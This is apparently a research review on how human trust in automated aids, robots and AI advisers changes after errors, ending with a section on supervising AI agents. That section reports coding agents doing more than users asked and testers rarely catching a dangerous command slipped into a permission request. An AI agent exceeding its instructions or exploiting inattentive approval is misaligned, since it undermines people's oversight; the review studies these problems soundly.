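Differences in how long checking takes probably explain part of the conflict. A life-support student could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four gauges. Accepting a wrong one meant extra manual work until a correct repair was complete, and each repair took a minute. If a check took ten seconds and an error added 100 seconds of work, the ratio would be 10, and checking would have remained worthwhile through 17 correct diagnoses after the early failure, which is most of the session. The ten- and 100-second figures are guesses, but they suggest that the experiment may have ended before the students had much reason to stop checking.

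Under the same guesses, students who had no early failure should have stopped checking after about 8 correct diagnoses. They kept checking, so something besides cost must have motivated them.

Still, the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that effort does affect how thoroughly students check. To verify the diagnosis of the most complex faults, students had to open the gauges and also intervene in the system and watch what happened. They were less thorough with these faults, especially if their aid carried out the repairs itself, and they skipped the intervention more often than the gauges.

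The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' experiment had to look away from a video again and again to check the automation, and an error in the simulator could not injure them. Checking should fade early when it takes continual effort and a missed error does little harm. The video also matters because complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automation for the operator's attention, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. The life-support students had two side tasks, but both were brief and probably less absorbing than a video.

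Alarms may also have helped sustain checking. The life-support students who checked diagnoses had an alarm to prompt them, while the drivers had to decide for themselves when to look. Alarms cannot be the whole explanation, because the students whom Bahner and colleagues had exposed to missed alarms kept up their extra checking during quiet periods, when nothing prompted them.

The instructions also differed between studies. The life-support experimenters told everyone to check the aid, whereas Ebinger and colleagues told their drivers nothing about the system's limits. Extra checking lasted in the studies with an instruction to check and faded in the one without, but the tasks differed in many other ways, so the instruction may not be the reason.

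Instructions alone are not enough. Most of the students to whom Bahner and colleagues gave only a warning still failed to catch the first missed alarm. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for evidence. The training experiments suggest that experiencing failures during practice can at least reduce it. Extra checking lasted longest among people who had both received instructions and noticed a failure, perhaps because the instructions gave them a checking routine and the failure gave them a reason to keep to it.

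The experiment with the improving aid needs a different explanation, because accuracy does not measure checking. Someone who follows an aid's advice on 60 percent of trials will get more answers right as the aid improves, without checking any more or less. Their trust could fall over the same period without affecting their accuracy, as long as they followed the aid just as often.

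## What slows, prevents or speeds the recovery of trust?

The clearest example of trust failing to recover is the aid that improved over 300 trials, from being right half the time to being right every time. People still trusted it less as the trials went on. Recovery can also stall when automation errs on tasks that people find easy, or when it keeps failing. Apologies and explanations can raise trust ratings, but the experiments that tested them did not measure whether people caught the next failure.

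### An aid that improved while trust fell

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, had 98 people judge whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares. The split was 51 to 49, and each picture appeared for 1.2 seconds. An aid recommended an answer before each picture appeared. For 53 people, its reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent, by ten percentage points every 50 trials. For the other 45, it fell from 100 to 50 percent in the same steps. Everyone rated their trust every ten trials. They knew that the aid made mistakes and that its accuracy might vary, but they never learned which answers were correct.

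Trust in the worsening aid started high and fell after a delay. Trust in the improving aid fell gradually and did not rise even over the last 50 trials, when the aid made no errors. In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid that started at 70 percent reliable, reached 100 percent in the fourth block of 50 trials and stayed there. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off.

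People may have dismissed the aid that started at 50 percent accuracy because, on a task with two possible answers, that is no better than a coin toss. But the ratings from the first block don't fit this explanation well, because people whose aid started at 70 percent trusted it less in that block than people whose aid started at 50 percent. The two groups came from separate experiments, so they may have differed in other ways.

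The lack of feedback may matter more. Without it, people could judge the aid only by comparing its answers with their own. If a person is right with probability *q*, the aid is right with probability *r*, and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

Suppose someone judges 70 percent of the pictures correctly without help (an invented figure). As the aid's reliability rises from 50 to 100 percent, the share of pictures on which it agrees with this person rises only from 50 to 70 percent. Someone who overrates their own judgement will blame the aid for the remaining disagreements. An aid that starts at 70 percent reliability agrees with this person 58 percent of the time, which is hard to tell from 50 percent over a few dozen trials.

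The same formula could explain why reliability affected trust more when people were more confident in their own ability, provided that confident people were also better at the task. Each ten-point increase in the aid's reliability adds four points of agreement for someone who is right 70 percent of the time, but none for someone who is guessing. The formula alone cannot explain why trust fell, because agreement rises as the aid improves. Trust may have fallen because people initially expected much more agreement than they got.

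People may also have stopped paying attention to the aid and missed its improvement, but their rising accuracy suggests that they still followed its advice at least some of the time. By contrast, the people whose aid started at 70 percent came to trust it more, but their accuracy stayed between 80 and 85 percent even when the aid was always right. They must therefore have rejected correct advice on at least 15 percent of those trials.

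The people whose aid started at 50 percent correct were not recovering from a first failure after a good run. Their aid made about 25 errors in its first 50 trials and 75 in all, compared with 30 for the aid that started at 70 percent. Unlike an operator whose aid fails after a long run of correct advice, they had no good record to weigh against the failures.

### Errors on easy cases

When nobody supplies the correct answers, people can recognise an aid's error only if they are fairly sure of the answer themselves, so errors on easy cases stand out. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested the effect of such errors in 2006 with an aid for detecting targets. In one experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In another, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and its errors on easy trials were either misses or false alarms. Quinn (2018), in *Exploring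 the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, cites this work as evidence that failures on tasks people find easy may do more harm to trust.

An operator who sees an aid miss an obvious target may reasonably suspect that it will miss hidden ones too. That inference works for a human colleague but can mislead with a machine, because what is hard for a person may be easy for the machine, and vice versa. Operators are also most likely to catch errors on easy cases without help. If the operator then stops using the aid, the loss is greatest on difficult cases, where the aid may be most useful.

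### Repeated failures

*Three strikes and you are out!*, a 2023 paper by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, reports an experiment on repeated failures. According to Innovation Toronto, 240 people worked with a robot colleague, and the researchers tested whether apologies, denials, explanations and promises could repair trust. None fully restored it after three mistakes.

The experiment doesn't establish a limit beyond which trust cannot return, although the title suggests one. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, point out that the robot kept failing, so trust may not have had time to recover before the next mistake. An unbiased learner's trust would also recover incompletely. The learner from the earlier section, who had counted 19 successes and 1 failure, would need 57 more successes to return to its earlier level of trust after three more failures. An apology could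 replace those successes only if it contained real information about the robot's future performance.

Esterwood says in a University of Michigan news release that a robot that has improved may not get the chance to show it if people long remember its failures, and Robert adds that people may work around the robot. In a 2023 World Economic Forum article, Esterwood advises that a robot should master a task before it tries to repair trust, since another failure could make the loss permanent.

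Trust can also recover while errors continue. In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) had ten younger adults (median age 26) use two assistive robots. One wiped shaving cream off a person's leg with a washcloth, and the other fed them with a spoon. Each robot did its task nine times, in three sets of three. The first set went well, and the other two included three deliberate errors in total, with at most two in either set. Participants filled in a questionnaire after each set.

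Ratings of the bathing robot's reliability and competence fell after the second set, in which errors began, but had almost returned to their starting level after the third. Ratings of the feeding robot fell and stayed down. Wald and colleagues suggest that the bathing errors may have seemed less severe. The mildest bathing error left some shaving cream on the leg, although in the worst the arm pressed down on the leg and the experimenters had to stop the robot. The feeding robot's worst error flung food at the person.

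Alternatively, the bathing robot's first error may have alarmed people because they did not know what it might do next, and a few more trials may have reassured them that it would not hurt them. That could justify feeling safer, but not rating the robot as reliable again when it had made three errors in six trials. The study had only ten participants, so the contrast between the robots is tentative. Still, the bathing trials show that a trust rating can recover without any improvement in performance.

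### Does distrust spread to other machines?

Researchers cite Muir and Moray's 1996 experiment both for and against the idea that distrust spreads within a system. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence that distrust can spread between similar machines. It analysed data from 16 people who each arranged 60 medicine deliveries in a simulated hospital. For each delivery, they could let a robot work alone or steer it by remote control. Each delivery involved a robot with a different name, and the robots succeeded 75 percent of the time when working alone.

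The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model to infer from people's behavior whether their trust was high or low. Trust could change after each delivery. High trust always stayed high after a success, but after a failure it turned low between 12 and 33 percent of the time, depending on how the robot accounted for the failure. One robot's failure therefore made people less willing to use the next robot.

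It was reasonable for distrust to spread between the robots, since they belonged to one fleet and were equally reliable. People may also have ignored the names and thought of all the robots as one. The experiment did not test whether distrust spreads to a machine with a different design or job, which would be harder to justify.

### Who recovers trust and who doesn't?

Some people never develop much trust to recover, like the "disbelievers" in Chung and Yang's experiment. Participants could check a threat detector's alerts against drone pictures, but they had to leave a steering task to do so. Disbelievers checked on 78 percent of trials, compared with 51 percent for the "Bayesian decision makers", the largest group.

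The extra checking lowered the disbelievers' steering scores, which averaged 562 out of 1,000 compared with 695 for the largest group. Their detection scores were only slightly higher, at 402 out of 500 compared with 387, and the difference was not significant. But the detection score also rewarded speed, so it may understate how many of the detector's errors they caught. Their caution was not unreasonable, because the detector was wrong about a third of the time.

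Chung and Yang tried to predict a person's type from personality and attitudes. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation and also tended to score higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions such as anxiety. Their model classified 70 percent of people correctly. Assigning everyone to the largest group would also have been right for 70 percent of the full sample, but it would not have identified anyone in the smaller groups, as the model sometimes did. Chung and Yang also describe a driving experiment by Liu and colleagues in which "confident" participants started with more trust than "skeptical" ones, lost it more slowly and regained more of it.

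Age may matter too. Wald and colleagues also tested the feeding robot on nine older adults, with a median age of 83, and found no significant change in their trust after the robot made errors. The researchers suggest that older people judged the robot on other grounds, such as whether it would replace human company. Some may also have kept their trust because they did not notice the errors. Only four of the nine mentioned any when asked whether the robot had performed as expected, compared with eight of nine younger adults. However, a direct comparison of the two groups' changes in trust found no significant difference.

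### What does an apology repair?

In the construction-robot experiment reported in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a robot fetched foam bricks for 30 students in one task and counted bricks in another. After failing, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants then regained 44 percent of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38 percent in the counting task. Every participant received the apology, so some of this recovery might have happened without it.

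The apology improved the robot's likeability more than its perceived competence. In the fetching task, ratings of its friendliness and communication returned to the high 70s, but competence ratings rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. This is reasonable, since the apology did not explain what went wrong. But the overall trust score combines these ratings, so it can recover largely because people find the robot pleasant.

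A success seems to have done more for trust than the apology did. On a 100-point scale, average trust was about 11 points higher after the robot fetched a brick correctly than after it apologised in that task, and about 12 points higher in the counting task. The order of the tasks varied, so at each success about half of the people had probably already seen the robot fail at the other task. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites Hancock and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis of 69 studies, in which robot performance was the strongest predictor of trust in robots generally.

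### Explanations that are true and explanations that are not

An explanation can justify a recovery of trust if it corrects a mistaken impression. In the experiment by Webb and colleagues, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined a request for help because it was rescuing someone the player could not see. Half of the players received the message "I'm busy," while the other half learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot became available again after 30 seconds.

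On a ten-point scale, trust fell from 8.1 to 4.3 among players who got the curt message and from 8.0 to 4.7 among those who got the explanation. By the end of the game, the curt-message group had regained about half of its lost trust, reaching 6.2, and the explanation group had regained nearly all of it, reaching 7.9. The explanation group's renewed trust was justified because the explanation was true and gave a good reason for the robot's refusal. But the explanation barely reduced the initial fall, which suggests that people needed to see the robot cooperate again before the explanation made a difference.

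A longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, gives weaker support. Trust fell by 6.4 points in the group without an explanation and by 5.8 points in the group with one. The two falls are almost the same size, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first was significant. The comparison may also reflect the rudeness of "I'm busy" as much as the value of the explanation. Because a refusal is not an error, the result may not apply to an aid that gives a wrong diagnosis.

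After each failure, a hospital robot gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. One long explanation blamed a smudged camera and claimed that the problem would not happen again because a staff member had cleaned the camera. The robots' success rate stayed at 75 percent throughout, so their later performance did not support the explanations. The table shows the changes in trust estimated by Mangalindan and colleagues' model.

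| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 100% | 21% |
| Robot fails and gives a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Robot fails and gives a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Robot fails, apologises and promises to do better | 67% | 4% |
| Robot fails and denies responsibility | 88% | 0% |
| Person steers the robot by hand | 14% | 0% |

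Mangalindan and colleagues conclude that long explanations repair trust best and denials protect it best. The evidence for this ranking is thin. Even if all 16 people had let the robots work alone every time, there would have been only about 240 failures, or 60 for each type of message, so a difference between 10 and 4 percent would amount to only a few cases. Every failure also came with a message, so the experiment cannot show whether any message worked better than none.

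Success was again the most effective repair. Each successful delivery gave someone with low trust a 21 percent chance of regaining high trust, or about an even chance within three successes. In the model, people who steered the robot by hand never regained high trust. This fits Gao and Lee's account, in which an operator who stops using the automation loses the chance to see it work.

The same figures suggest that denials, which shift the blame elsewhere, would sustain trust best over time. For someone who always lets the robots work alone, trust would be high about 84 percent of the time with denials, 79 percent with short explanations, 74 percent with long explanations and 67 percent with apologies and promises.

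That trust was not justified under the experiment's scoring rules. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand earned 30. At 75 percent reliability, letting the robot work alone earned 12.5 points on average, so people would have scored more by steering every time. The robot would have needed to succeed about 87 percent of the time to match steering by hand. People may have let it work alone to save effort, but a message that made them more willing to do so lowered the score they could expect.

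### Why do denials work in some experiments and fail in others?

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes earlier work on repeated failures, in which denials were consistently the least effective response and apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well. The hospital experiment seems to contradict this, but each robot in it had a different name, so nobody heard the same robot deny responsibility twice. A single denial may be believable, but a robot that blames something else every time it fails gives people reason to doubt its honesty as well as its reliability.

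Promises carry a similar risk. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews research on repair, reports that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. An operator who believes the promise has reason to expect fewer failures, so the next one is more surprising. A promise can therefore speed recovery only if somebody has fixed the fault.

The kind of failure can also affect how well trust recovers. Quinn had 74 students dispatch taxis with automation that was right 80 percent of the time and either apologised for its errors or denied them. Apologies repaired trust better when the messages presented the failures as a lack of competence rather than a lack of integrity. For denials, the kind of failure made no significant difference. Each student saw 80 failures and rated trust only after each block of 200 trials, so the experiment provides little evidence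 about recovery from any single failure.

Timing may determine whether a repair affects behaviour. Quinn describes a 2015 experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner in which people decided whether to follow a simulated robot guide that had previously failed. Apologies and promises affected people's choices only if they came immediately before the decision. A well-timed message could help people use a robot that has improved, but it could also persuade them to follow one that is still unreliable.

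Human-like features have mixed effects. Quinn cites work from 2016 in which people were more likely to follow the advice of more human-like agents, and a human-like appearance reduced the effect of failures. But *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* reports that apologies, denials and promises led people to rate a robot's integrity lower when it looked human than when it looked like a machine. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people generally preferred chatbot apologies that included an explanation. However, the study had no condition without an apology, and liking an apology doesn't mean a person has good reason to trust the system again.

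### Repair and the next failure

None of these repair experiments measured whether people became better or worse at catching the next failure, so they cannot show whether an apology makes people less vigilant. In several, participants were alerted to the failures. A system administrator reported every failed hospital delivery, and in Quinn's taxi task a panel turned red when the automation failed. An apology could reduce vigilance, because in the life-support experiment people caught later failures well while their trust was still low, and a message that raises trust without improving the automation might remove some of that caution.

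A repair is more likely to help detection if it gives the operator information about when the automation will fail. This can be done by telling people about the automation's limits beforehand or by showing how confident it is in each answer. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* calls such measures "trust dampening" because they can prevent people from trusting a system too much.

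Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid gives 100 diagnoses and marks 10 as uncertain. Five of the 100 are wrong, including 4 of the marked ones. The marked diagnoses are then right 60 percent of the time, and the other 90 about 99 percent of the time. An operator who sees a marked diagnosis fail can check the marked ones closely and, with good reason, keep relying on the rest. The one unmarked error would be harder to catch, because the operator would have no warning and good reason not to expect it.

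## How do people treat an AI adviser after seeing it err?

People usually rely less on an AI adviser once they learn that it has been wrong. How much less depends on how many errors they saw and whether anyone told them the correct answers. A distrustful person may reject good advice along with bad, so relying less on an adviser doesn't necessarily mean catching its errors. Experiments can measure how much people say they trust the adviser, how often they accept its correct advice, and how often they reject its wrong advice, but only the last of these corresponds to detecting a later failure.

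### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical algorithm. People were especially averse to the algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they saw it outperform the human. Dietvorst et al. attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.

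Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* chose once whether to tie their pay to the future predictions of the algorithm or of the human. That choice can show that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, but not whether they would later return to it. Someone who would return after three good forecasts makes the same choice as someone who never would. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to keep offering advice after the error and record what people do with it each time.

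### Ten rounds of flood forecasts

*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) reports an experiment in which 87 people played the manager of a flood protection organisation. In each of ten rounds, participants forecast a river's water level, saw an adviser's forecast, and could then revise their own. They then learned the actual level and paid for every centimetre of error. The experimenters told 42 people that the advice came from an algorithm and 45 that it came from a human expert, but both groups saw the same advice. The adviser's first forecast was badly wrong, and following it cost 30 percent of a participant's starting money, but the other nine forecasts were good.

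The researchers measured how far people moved from their own forecast towards the adviser's. Someone who first says 200 centimetres, sees advice of 300 and settles on 240 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. Participants discovered the error only after their final forecast in round 1, so the round 1 weight shows how much they relied on the adviser before noticing the failure, and the round 2 weight shows how much they did just after.

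Between those two rounds, the weight on the algorithm's advice changed by almost the same amount as the weight on the expert's. This is weak evidence against algorithm aversion, because the true difference could be as large as about 0.27 in either direction, and the average weight was only 0.36. From round 2 to round 10, the weight on the algorithm's advice rose by 0.28 more than the weight on the expert's, though the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 0.57.

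Participants may have forgiven the algorithm easily because they also saw its average error over 34 periods and could weigh one bad forecast against a long record, though they had not experienced any of that record themselves when the error came. Leffrang and colleagues compared only rounds 1, 2 and 10, so they do not show how many good forecasts recovery took. They also had no comparison group that saw no bad forecast, so some of the increase might have happened anyway as people got used to the task. All the later advice was good, so the experiment measured whether people accepted correct advice and could not test whether they would catch a second failure.

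### Confident wrong answers

Trust recovered much less in the experiments in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023). Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its percentage confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

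The AI was normally right 70 percent of the time. Its confidence ranged from 45 to 85 percent when it was right and from 20 to 55 percent when it was wrong. The best rule was therefore to accept any answer with a confidence of at least 45 percent, which gives the correct verdict about 91 percent of the time. People who saw only normal answers reached about that level, so they had learned to use the confidence figures nearly as well as possible.

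For another group, the AI gave only wrong answers in rounds 11 to 15, with confidence between 70 and 100 percent. It then returned to normal for the remaining 45 rounds. This group bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78 percent of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89 percent in the group that saw only normal answers. Five right answers with very low confidence also reduced bets, but by less.

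Another experiment varied the number of confident errors. The table shows the estimated drop in bets after the errors and how people were doing in the last 20 rounds, long after the AI had returned to normal.

| Confident errors in a row | Drop in average bet | Average bet after round 40 | Correct judgements after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not apply | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 0.5 cents (not significant) | 6.4 cents | 88% |
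| 3 | 0.8 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 1.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 1.2 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 0.9 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

A single confident error had no clear effect. After five, people's bets were still much lower at the end of the session, although they again judged the answers almost as accurately as people who had seen no confident errors. The figures do not rise or fall steadily with the number of errors, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

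The lasting caution after five errors may have been reasonable. In its normal state, the AI gave an answer with at least 70 percent confidence in about a quarter of rounds, and those answers were always right. By the end of the session, someone who had seen five confident errors would also have seen about 14 confident answers that were right, a success rate of 74 percent. With only one confident error, the rate would have been about 94 percent. An unbiased learner who counted every confident answer equally would also have trusted such answers less by the end.

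This caution cost people money, however. Gains and losses were the same size, so anyone more likely to be right than wrong would have earned the most, on average, by always betting the full 10 cents. People who had seen five confident errors earned 4.0 cents per round, while those who had seen none earned 5.2 cents.

A bet is also an unusual measure of trust, because participants could bet that the AI was wrong. A low bet shows that people were unsure of their own verdict, possibly because they no longer believed the confidence figure. The share of correct judgements counts both right answers that people accepted and wrong answers that they rejected, so it does not show how well they caught errors.

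### Conversations with a language model

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, give advice in ordinary prose and can argue for it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments with two language models that OpenAI released in 2025. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

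The experimenters controlled the model's accuracy by telling it which answer to argue for. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the model was right in all, half, or none of the first four conversations. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which the students felt unsure about, the model always disagreed with them, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly.

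The table separates the three outcomes. The counts follow from the published percentages, which determine the last row only roughly.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Students who accepted correct advice on the fifth question | Students who followed wrong advice on the fifth question | Rated reliability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 15 of 16 | 23 of 24 | 4.1 |
| Right half of the time | 20 of 23 | 15 of 21 | 3.9 |
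| Always wrong | About half | About three-quarters | 2.5 |

Students gave the adviser that was always wrong a much lower rating, but most of them still followed it when it was wrong again. Their distrust seems to have made them reject more correct advice than wrong advice. The last row covers only 36 students, so the gap between its two figures could be partly chance. Still, nothing in that row suggests that noticing four errors made people better at telling good advice from bad. Students whose adviser was right half of the time were more usefully cautious. Of these 21 students, 6 rejected its wrong advice, compared with 1 of 24 whose adviser had always been right.

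The students doubted their own answers, so they had little else to rely on. In the third experiment, by contrast, the fifth conversation was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who got feedback, 67 percent followed the wrong advice if the adviser had always been right before, but only 21 percent did if it had always been wrong.

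This is the clearest evidence that seeing a language model err can help people resist its later errors, at least when they already know the answer. But the adviser was never right on the last question, so the experiment could not measure how much correct advice these students would have rejected. Some may have concluded that the adviser was always wrong and rejected its answer without looking more closely at its arguments.

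Some students saw a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer instead of having a conversation with the model. Among those given feedback, 25 percent followed a wrong message after four right ones, compared with 6 percent after four wrong ones. Earlier errors reduced reliance on both kinds of advice, but students found a wrong answer harder to reject when they could discuss it with the model.

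The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers, who were other participants, and gave feedback to all 263 people receiving advice. When the model had been right in all four earlier conversations, 90 percent of people adopted its answer in the fifth, compared with 55 percent when it had been right in only half of them. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent. A mixed record reduced adoption more for the model than for humans, much as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict. But people had followed the model far more often to begin with, and even with a mixed record they followed it at least as often as a human with the same record.

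The comparison measures more than attitudes to machines. Participants did not know whether their adviser was a human or an AI, although 94 percent of those with the language model guessed that it was an AI. The model also wrote messages about four times as long as the humans' and could usually explain a correct answer, whereas some human advisers defended correct answers with bad reasoning. A good record may have helped human advisers less because their explanations undermined it.

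These experiments measure how people lose trust in an adviser but not how they regain it, because none of the advisers that made errors went on to give a long run of good advice. Each made two or four errors in four conversations. The experiments show that trust can fall quickly. In the first experiment, when the adviser that was always wrong disagreed with students, 56 percent adopted its answer in the first conversation and 35 percent in the fourth. For the adviser that was right half of the time, the share fell from 77 to 54 percent.

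### When nobody supplies the correct answer

People did not adjust to the adviser's quality without feedback. The 128 students in the second experiment never learned the correct answers, and about 90 percent of them adopted the adviser's answer in the last conversation, regardless of how accurate the adviser had been.

In the first conversation, about a question they felt sure of, 88 percent of the students switched to the adviser's answer when it was right and 54 percent when it was wrong. Many therefore resisted a false claim, yet they relied on the adviser just as much later. The researchers suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. People seem to learn much less from a failure they only suspect than from one that somebody confirms.

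Operators of conventional aids often get that confirmation from the process, as the life-support students did from the alarm light. Someone who asks a language model about history or a medical symptom may never find out that the answer was wrong, or only months later, when many other things could explain a bad result. Many users don't look for confirmation either. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

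The errors are also harder to see. When the language model argued for a wrong answer, it made false statements in 94 percent of conversations, but they were part of fluent explanations. People were more likely to adopt its answer if its opening message had flattered them, though the experimenters did not vary flattery deliberately, so it may not have been the cause. Contradictions can reveal an error, and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a ChatGPT user who trusted it less because its answers to simple questions were inconsistent. But in that paper's controlled experiment, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so a reader looking for one would have missed the other nine errors.

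Another problem is that chatbots usually express confidence in words. Participants in Dhuliawala and colleagues' study saw a percentage instead and quickly learned what it meant. Ryser and colleagues point to research in which a confident tone and coherent language led users to overestimate how reliable the answers were. A user who discovers a confidently worded error has reason to discount confident wording, but this doesn't help them find the next error if the chatbot words nearly everything confidently.

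### How much trust do everyday users lose?

Many chatbot users say that errors have not changed their trust. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT's "hallucinations", or plausible-sounding but false answers. Of those who used such systems, 49 percent reported unchanged trust, 20 percent a minor loss and 31 percent a significant loss.

These figures don't describe reactions to a first noticed error. Only about two-thirds of the users had knowingly encountered a hallucination, so some of the 49 percent may have had no error to react to. Others had expected errors from the start and would have learned little from seeing one. A few people seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they were shown an example of a hallucination. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure.

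About one in nine said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One person trusted the information fully when errors were acceptable, but only "70-80%" when it had to be correct. The chatbot is equally reliable in both cases, so this person was probably describing whether they would check the information, which should depend on the stakes. A survey question only about whether trust has changed would miss this adjustment.

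Stated trust can also fall without a visible change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that compares the claims in a language model's answers with evidence from research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate change. It also compared interfaces rather than behaviour before and after an error.

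### Does distrust stay with the kind of question that failed?

A conventional aid usually does one job, so its failure is evidence of how well it will do that job next time. A language model may correct grammar, plan a trip and solve equations within an hour, and may be good at one of these but poor at another. Someone who sees it fail at equations should check its mathematics more closely, but has much less reason to doubt its grammar corrections.

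Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether people distrust an AI only on the kind of question it gets wrong. They mixed trivia and maths questions and made the AI confidently wrong on only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. The drop was smaller on questions where the AI had not misled people, but it was still more than half as large.

It was reasonable for some distrust to spread from one kind of question to the other. The same system answered both and displayed its confidence in the same way, so participants could suspect that its confidence figures had become unreliable in general. But the screen showed which kind of question they were looking at, which helped them keep the two apart. Chatbot conversations have no such labels, so users must decide whether a mistake about a date reflects a problem with the chatbot's history, its arithmetic or all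 of its answers.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for three more realistic tasks: grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI had a different fixed accuracy on each task. People who ended one task with an estimate of the AI's accuracy 10 points higher than others' started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. If the same holds for losses, a user whose estimate fell by 20 points during grammar checking would start travel planning with an estimate 6 to 8 points lower. Part of this link may arise because some people give high or low estimates whatever they have seen.

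Biswas and colleagues are too strict in expecting a rational user to start afresh with each task. A system that does one task well is likely to be better than average at others, and a user cannot know in advance how closely performance on different tasks is related. Biswas and colleagues also found that, within a task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as an unbiased learner would. This counts against the idea that people always overreact to an AI's errors, but it means that a mistaken expectation carried over from the previous task takes longer to correct.

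Distrust can also spread to other AI systems. Biswas and colleagues describe work by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. They also describe experiments by Manoli and colleagues in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to AI systems in general, more than they would for humans.

People who do distinguish between kinds of question may still misjudge which ones the model will get wrong. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examined how people revise their expectations about one question after seeing a language model answer another. Explaining the change, one person wrote that the model "had a problem with an easy question". Another reasoned that both answers could be found by searching online, so a model that failed on one would probably fail on the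 other. Such inferences can mislead users, as they can with a target-detection aid. Users may then check the model closely on questions it answers reliably and accept its answers on questions it gets wrong.

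## What does the asymmetry mean for people who supervise AI agents?

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody uses it, but an AI agent can act on its own mistakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The operator may approve each action in advance, watch the agent and interrupt it if needed, or review the finished work. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that the operator must now judge whether the agent should have acted at all, and that most research on trust in AI has studied systems that only recommend or inform.

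An operator who notices an error can make two opposite mistakes. They can take work away from an agent that would still do most of it well, or they can check closely for a while, find nothing, and stop before the next error. The first mistake can lead to the second, because an operator who reacts to one error by requiring approval for every action may soon face hundreds of requests and stop reading them.

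There is little evidence of underuse. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. Developers were most likely to take over the work when the agent had done more than they asked, but they did so in only 13 percent of those cases. They may have taken over simply because clicking "undo" was easier than explaining what to reverse. The takeovers also don't show whether developers gave the agent less work afterwards.

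### Requests that people stop reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, and users do reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes.

Anthropic tested whether people would catch a dangerous command by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

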